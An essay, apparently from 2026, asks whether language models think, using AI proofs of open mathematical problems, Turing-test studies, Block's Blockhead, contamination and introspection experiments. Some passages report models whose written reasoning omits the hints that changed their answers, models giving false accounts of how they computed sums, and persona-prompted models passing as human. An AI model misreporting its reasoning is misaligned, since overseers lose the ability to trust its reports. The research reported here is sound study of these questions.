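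djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that dozens of open problems fell within a few months, either to AI or to people who relied heavily on it. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a tireless machine could hit on by trying one case after another. But Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. In any case, trying cases would not have settled the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space has infinitely many subspaces, so Claude had to prove that its operator preserves none of them.

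### Recall, recombination and search

A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written, but sometimes an "open" problem has already been solved and the experts have missed it. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that solved one of Paul Erdős's problems without mentioning him. That is retrieval, though very useful. By contrast, mathematicians had searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, and nobody seriously thinks the training data already contained one that they had missed.

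A more careful sceptic can say that models only interpolate. The word originally meant estimating a value between known ones, such as a girl's height at seven from her heights at six and eight. Applied to reasoning, it could mean that a model can solve only problems that closely resemble solved ones. The 2026 results refute that claim, because mathematicians know the solved problems in their fields well and had not managed to adapt any of those solutions.

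The word could also mean that a model only combines methods that people have already invented, and the evidence for this is quite good. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use a favourite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that in March Terence Tao expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require either a new kind of mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had connected. Mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in Claude's proof.

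However, Sauer also says that mathematicians have only a few tricks and reuse them constantly. If combining old methods in new places is interpolation, so is most published mathematics, and the term doesn't distinguish models from people. Sauer was stunned to find his trick in such different places, and he called both solutions "deeply creative". A sceptic could still ask for something rarer, such as the idea of a group, which grew out of Évariste Galois's work on equations and changed what mathematicians study. Nothing in the 2026 record is clearly of that kind, though hardly any human thinkers have produced such an idea either.

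A model trained on human text is also not necessarily limited to human methods. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned partly through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself, and a similar kind of training could lead a language model to new techniques.

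Zador prefers another comparison, with Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining far more moves than any person could. He thinks Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis looks like brute force. A mathematician who tries several approaches and abandons most of them is also searching, but there is no limit to what a mathematician may try next, whereas a chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If every step of a proof had just ten plausible continuations, there would be 100 million different routes eight steps long, too many to write down in 20 million tokens. So the model must have been good at choosing which steps to try, and calling this "search" doesn't explain how it chose.

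The argument from rationality requires that models hardly ever infer correctly, and their record makes that hard to believe. The record won't persuade someone who, like Searle, thinks that no program reasons, however well it performs.

### Proofs that people don't understand

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that the achievement is smaller than it looks. They point out that mathematicians value a proof because anyone with the training can follow it and see for themselves why the theorem is true. Human proofs are full of gaps and often contain small mistakes, but people can share them, discuss them and learn from them. A formal proof has no gaps, and a machine can check it without understanding anything. They argue that a real proof must give people insight, and that Claude's millions of lines of code have not done so.

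Others say much the same. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said a year earlier that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

On the other side, *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) cites David Hilbert's definition, given about a century ago, of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Claude's code meets that standard better than almost any journal article. Nesterov adds that mathematicians have long boasted of the definition without writing their own proofs to fit it.

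Mathematicians can decide what to call a proof, but their decision won't tell us whether Claude reasoned, because whether people can learn from a text depends partly on them, and they have no effect on whether its author reasoned. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki published a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, about 500 pages long. Hardly anyone could follow it, and most experts now reject it, but nobody doubts that he was reasoning. Students can also gain plenty of insight from a textbook, even though a textbook doesn't think.

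A correct proof doesn't establish that the solver understood the problem either. In 2016 a program solved a problem about colouring whole numbers by working through an enormous number of cases. Its proof was correct and filled 200 terabytes, but few people would say that the program understood the problem. A better test of understanding is whether a solver can explain the main idea and use it elsewhere. At least one AI proof contained an idea that was useful for another problem. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points, and that a week later human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

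### Seventeen million lines and five pages

The Riemann proof seems to fail badly by the "less is more" criterion, which requires an intelligent system to work with few ideas. The proof had 17 million lines, and Cutts calculates that a person would need more than 13 working years just to read it.

But the proof may be much longer than its ideas require. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had made it long partly for fun. He wrote that he had gone for length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary. He had first said that the written version was 250,000 pages long, but that was a joke, and the real figure was 60,000.

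The paper on the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026). It would be unfair to compare its length with that of the Lean code, which spells out steps that a paper for experts leaves out. But five pages can't hold many ideas, so at least once a model has solved a famous problem with only a few. The criterion also requires the same few ideas to work in many places. Sauer's trick, which worked on two very different problems, is a small example.

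Mathematicians don't usually find the shortest argument first either. McBurnett reports that Tao wants his colleagues to spend less effort on being first and more on digesting proofs, until each theorem has been "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

### Uneven ability

Litt (2026) says in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years earlier, AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers. They have since improved enormously but unevenly. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimated in October that AI made him only about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often did in minutes what would have taken him hours. It was good at some parts and still pretty bad at others. Researchers call such ability "jagged", and Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with Litt, suggests that it may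 stay jagged.

A model's successes and failures at reasoning are both evidence about its abilities, and neither is a reason to dismiss the other. Psychologists treat people's results this way. In 1966 Peter Wason showed people four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they had to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, and only about one person in ten gets it. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox used the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, with cards for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nearly three quarters of their students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two puzzles have the same logical form, so the natural conclusion is that human reasoning depends heavily on familiar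 content, not that people can't reason or that they reason well about everything.

Models should be judged the same way as people. A model that subtracts the small kiwis makes a bad mistake, but so does a person who turns over the 4. A person who can prove a new theorem can also solve Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, given a pencil and enough patience, but models' abilities don't go together as people's do. They seem to depend on the training data, on how many details the model has to keep track of, and on whether something can check the answer. Lean can reject a faulty step at once, which helps both in training and when the model is working on a proof. No comparable tool can detect a confusing explanation, and the Riemann proof is correct but almost unreadable.

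Success and failure also bear differently on whether models think. If a model finds even one proof that it could not have remembered or reached by blind trial, it has done something we would call reasoning in a person, and failures on other problems don't change that, however many there are. Those failures show that the ability is less general. Generality matters a great deal for intelligence, which by definition covers many domains, but less for thinking, which can be limited to one domain, as it is for a chess player who thinks about chess but has no common sense.

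## Why thinking is hard to test for

A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether the person or program that found it was thinking. Turing's test, the best-known attempt, relies entirely on behaviour.

### The imitation game

Turing considered "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

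The questions in Turing's test can be about almost anything. His examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply to the sum takes 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. An instant, correct answer would reveal that the respondent was a machine.

Turing saw that his imitation game might be unfair, because a machine could lose because it thinks very differently from a person. He answered that this objection needn't trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. On this view, a machine that loses may still be able to think, though winning counts in its favour.

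He also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, though people often treat the figure as the pass mark. In 2014, for example, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test because it had fooled 33% of the judges.

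Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a much more careful version. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research service. Each interrogator had two text chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The software delayed the machine's messages so its speed wouldn't reveal it. Some language models received only basic instructions, while others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

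| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the machine as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with its persona far more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. The experiment included ELIZA, the simple program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators weren't guessing at random, since ELIZA would then also have scored about 50%. In a later experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 scored 59%, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

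Turing's forecast would also be a low pass mark, because even ELIZA nearly met it. The online participants correctly identified the person in 73% of their games against ELIZA.

In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett compares the Turing test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns an unreliable judgement into an indisputable result. In practice, the test's result is less clear, because the same model can pass with one prompt and fail with another.

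### What a pass measures

Turing expected interrogators to ask about things like chess and arithmetic, but only 12% of the games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

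If interrogators in a Turing test go by slang, a model can beat the average student by using more of it. Jones and Bergen deny that a model could pass the test with superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with, but using more slang would meet that requirement.

In a test in Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked 36 judges to tell a human from ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT to fail, partly because everyday Finnish is very different from the formal language. The judges could take as long as they liked. Seventeen identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. When judges relied on language, such as colloquial expressions, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or probed for known weaknesses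 of language models.

The model had also written its own role prompt after reading the human players' instructions. Bergen had suggested that models could appear human but perhaps couldn't work out for themselves how to do it. This model apparently could, although the software helped by specifying how long each answer should be.

Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a player can pass as a member of a particular social group. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Their difficulty didn't show that they couldn't think, so a machine's failure to pass as a person isn't good evidence that it can't think either.

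In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) compares the test to a television cooking contest, in which the winner is whoever made the dish these particular judges liked best. He distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have an ordinary conversation and accept what they read, from "incredulous" experts, who probe for weaknesses. He thinks current models pass with the first group and fail with the second. He concludes that it doesn't matter whether models are really intelligent, because we should check what they tell us either way. That is sensible advice about trust, but it doesn't answer whether they think, because reliability neither requires thinking, as a good encyclopaedia shows, nor follows from it.

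The test would be more demanding if the judges were experts, had more time and were rewarded for being right. Rapaport lists 18 things for them to look for, including making plans, acting without a prompt and caring about the truth. He also objects that models draw inferences without a "reasoning module" and change their minds without a "belief revision module". But he says a judge should see only the output, which can't show whether a machine has either module, so behaviour is not enough to test for thinking if such modules matter.

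### Blockhead

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He first removed the human judges from Turing's test, because they might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to ELIZA, a program he had written. Block replaced the judges' verdict with a definition under which a machine has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

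His machine with a gigantic table of replies, which philosophers call Blockhead, meets this definition without being intelligent. The number of different conversations two people could type in an hour is finite, so programmers could in principle list them all and keep those in which one side's replies are sensible. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and sends the next line. It can discuss poetry or comfort someone who is grieving, but all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers.

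Nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings only 30 tokens long is

50,000³⁰ = 5³⁰ × 10¹²⁰ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴⁰

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of 30 tokens, which is only a sentence or two. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these strings are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10³⁰ sensible strings, far more than all the computers in the world could store.

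This doesn't affect Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be logically possible. If it is, behaviour doesn't logically guarantee thought. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagreed in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a judge should in principle be able to detect this from its replies. The judge might notice that it doesn't know today's news, since its programmers wrote all its replies in advance, but someone who has just spent a month at sea wouldn't know the news either.

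Blockhead doesn't show that any real system looks up its replies. Millière and Buckner point out that language models write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated the limit at about 3.6 bits per weight, or roughly 450 gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Sensible answers to a very wide range of questions are therefore strong evidence that a machine isn't using a complete table, but weaker evidence that it reasons, because it might be using shortcuts that take up far less room. To check for shortcuts, researchers can test the model on questions where these would give wrong answers, or change its internal states and see how its output changes.

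### Contamination and shortcuts

A test score measures performance, but testers usually want to know about competence, the underlying ability. The two can differ when the training data contains the test questions or very similar ones, a problem called contamination. In 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from a programming contest website. It solved all ten that were old enough to be in its training data and none of the ten recent ones.

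How much a good score should change your mind depends on how likely that score would be with and without the ability:

odds after the test = odds before × P(good score if it has the ability) / P(good score if it doesn't)

Suppose a model with the ability being tested has a 90% chance of a good score, and a model that lacks the ability but has seen the questions has an 80% chance. A good score then multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by only 1.125. If the questions are new and the second model's chance drops to 10%, a good score multiplies those odds by nine.

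The obvious remedy for contamination is to write new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 arithmetic problems to match a popular school-level benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well as before. So contamination had inflated some scores, but it didn't explain most of the models' ability to solve the problems. Unsolved mathematical problems are a stronger safeguard, because there is no known answer for a model to have memorised.

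New questions don't help if the same shortcut works on them. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues studied models that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on the usual test. But they also tended to say that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", apparently because the sentences share so many words. This shortcut had worked on the usual test because when two sentences there shared most of their words, one usually did follow from the other.

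Researchers can rule out some shortcuts by controlling what a model learns from. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models were trained only on sentences where the verb came right next to its subject. Making the verb agree with the neighbouring word would have worked equally well in training, but the models also got the agreement right in new sentences with many words between the subject and the verb. This is good evidence that they had learned something closer to the real grammatical rule. Other abilities would need their own experiments, and nobody can retrain a large commercial model for each one.

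### Failures caused by the test

A low score can be misleading too. Some researchers found that language models did worse than people on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man by the doors is holding are mine". But the people had received instructions and a lot of practice, while the models had received neither. When Andrew Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples in 2022, they did better than the people had.

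The form of the input can also cause failures. Models have often miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but they read the word as one or a few tokens, not as ten letters, so the mistake is weak evidence about whether they can count. Counting words or objects in a list would be a fairer test.

Someone who blames a model's failure on the format of a test should say which change would fix the problem, and then try it. Otherwise, any failure could be explained away. Lampinen's explanation passed this check because the models improved when he gave them examples. If a model keeps failing after several such changes, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the ability.

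### What models say about themselves

We often find out what people are thinking by asking them. Turing imagined questioning a machine about its poetry, as in an oral examination. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Rapaport doubts that a language model's answer to such a question would reveal why it chose the words. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns when translating a text about the mathematician Vera T. Sós, and it replied that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked him how he knew this was the real explanation and not just more plausible text. Fortnow conceded that one could hope for an oversimplified account at best.

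There are two general reasons to doubt a model's statements about its own mind. A model trained on many people's descriptions of their minds can produce similar ones whether or not they are true of it. Developers also train models in how to describe themselves. In 2022, Google's LaMDA wrote to an engineer, Blake Lemoine, that it was a person and was afraid of being switched off. ChatGPT, released a few months later, usually responded that as a language model it had no feelings or beliefs. Training could have produced either statement whether or not it was true, so neither is much use as evidence.

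Models can give false accounts of how they reached an answer. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and looking up the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from.

The reasoning that models write out before they answer can be misleading too. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

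People also give false explanations without realising it. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred whichever pair was on the right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. When asked whether its position might have influenced them, nearly all denied it. The shoppers were obviously thinking, so a model that gives a false explanation may still be thinking too. But because explanations can be false, we can't find out how a model thinks, or whether it does, simply by asking it.

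### Planting a concept

A better test would ask a model about an internal state that researchers know about but the model couldn't have learned about from text. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried this in October 2025. He found a vector for a concept such as shouting by comparing a model's activations on text in capital letters with its activations on the same text in ordinary letters. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its mind and asked whether it noticed one. He added the vector to its activations in some trials and added nothing in others. In one of the successful trials, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought about loudness or shouting.

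A model that has already started to write about shouting could infer from its own words that something is going on. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it named the concept, and then named it correctly. Under the best conditions, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported noticing anything. The injections might have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model still answered no.

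In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, it more often replied that it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal states, not just on whether the word fitted the conversation.

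Later work has supported part of this. In December 2025 Ely Hahami and colleagues got the same 20% success rate with a far smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. But its performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for instance by asking it to pick the injected concept from a list. It was better at judging an injection's strength, and chose the right one of four levels up to 70% of the time, against 25% by chance. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that the models they tested could detect that something unusual had happened, but often couldn't identify the injected concept. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

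These experiments are good evidence that what a model says about itself sometimes depends on what is happening inside it. But a model that misses four injections out of five doesn't report its internal states reliably. The experiments also don't directly test whether models think, because a creature can presumably think without being able to report its thoughts, as when a dog works out how to open a gate.

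### Rival definitions

Even a perfectly controlled experiment can't settle the matter for people who disagree about what they are looking for. Suppose that a model finds a new proof after writing millions of tokens, and that everyone agrees it didn't copy the proof:

| What someone requires | What the proof shows |
|---|---|
| Solving many kinds of problem | Evidence of intelligence, but only in mathematics |
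| Solving problems with few ideas and little effort | Possibly evidence against intelligence |
| Moving between states that have content | Evidence of thinking, if the model's states have content |
| Being answerable to others for one's claims | Very little, unless people hold the model to what it wrote |
| Something more than running a program | Nothing |

Millière and Buckner recommend that people state what they mean by words such as "reasoning" before arguing over whether models do it. This resolves some disputes, because two people may find that they disagree only about a word. But a functionalist and Searle would still disagree about what it takes for a state to be about something.

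### Moving standards

Sceptics are sometimes right to change the test after a machine passes it, though defenders of AI often complain that they do so every time. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess. People then rightly stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence, because they had learned that a machine could excel at chess without being generally intelligent.

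Enthusiasts change standards too, as when the University of Reading treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark. Either side needs a reason for the change besides disliking the result. It is reasonable to change a test after discovering that a program passed it by using a shortcut, but not merely because a machine passed.

One remedy is for researchers to commit to their predictions beforehand. Segersven and Henttonen publicly registered their prediction that judges would recognise the model, and how they would test it, and then had to report that they were wrong. Sceptics could similarly say now which results would change their minds. Rapaport's list of things models can't do is a useful start, though he admits that models improve so quickly that they may already do some of them.

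### Thinkers that aren't animals

Doctors check a new medical test by trying it on patients known to have the disease and patients known not to have it. We can't check a test for machine thinking this way, because there is no machine that everyone agrees thinks. The only agreed examples of thinkers are humans and some other animals. They all have neurons, living bodies and a long evolutionary history, so we can't tell from them which of these thinking requires.

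Block thought that internal processing matters to intelligence but doesn't have to be like ours. He imagined that we trade with Martians for years, enjoy their films and write for their journals, and then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. Blockhead is a clear example of the wrong kind of processing, but we can't work out from it alone which other kinds are wrong.

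Psychologists who study animals partly solve this problem by testing a narrow ability and claiming no more than the test shows. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and worms, which the birds prefer. Jays that had learned that worms go bad looked for the worms after four hours but for the peanuts after five days. Jays that had never found a rotten worm still looked for worms after five days. The researchers had removed the food before each search, so the birds couldn't have smelled it. Clayton and Dickinson concluded that the jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. The researchers called this "episodic-like" memory because they couldn't tell whether the jays consciously relived the event as people do.

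The same approach works with language models, but imitation is harder to rule out. The jays had never read how people remember things, so there was no reason to suspect them of imitating us. A model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so we would expect it to sound like a thinker even if it were only a good mimic. Researchers therefore learn more from behaviour that imitation can't easily explain, such as a correct report of an injected concept.

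### What researchers can test now

Researchers can study several questions about current models with ordinary experiments, without first solving the mind-body problem. They can test whether a model's skill extends to problems unlike those it trained on, whether a particular internal state affects its answers, and whether good arguments change its answers more often than bad ones. Many of these experiments require access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private.

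Researchers can test whether a model has beliefs only once someone has defined belief. If a belief is a state that carries information about the world and guides what a system infers and does, researchers can look for one inside the model. If having beliefs also requires that others hold the believer responsible, researchers would have to study how people treat the model as well.

No experiment on a language model can show which of these accounts of belief is right. People who think that thought requires consciousness have a further problem, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.
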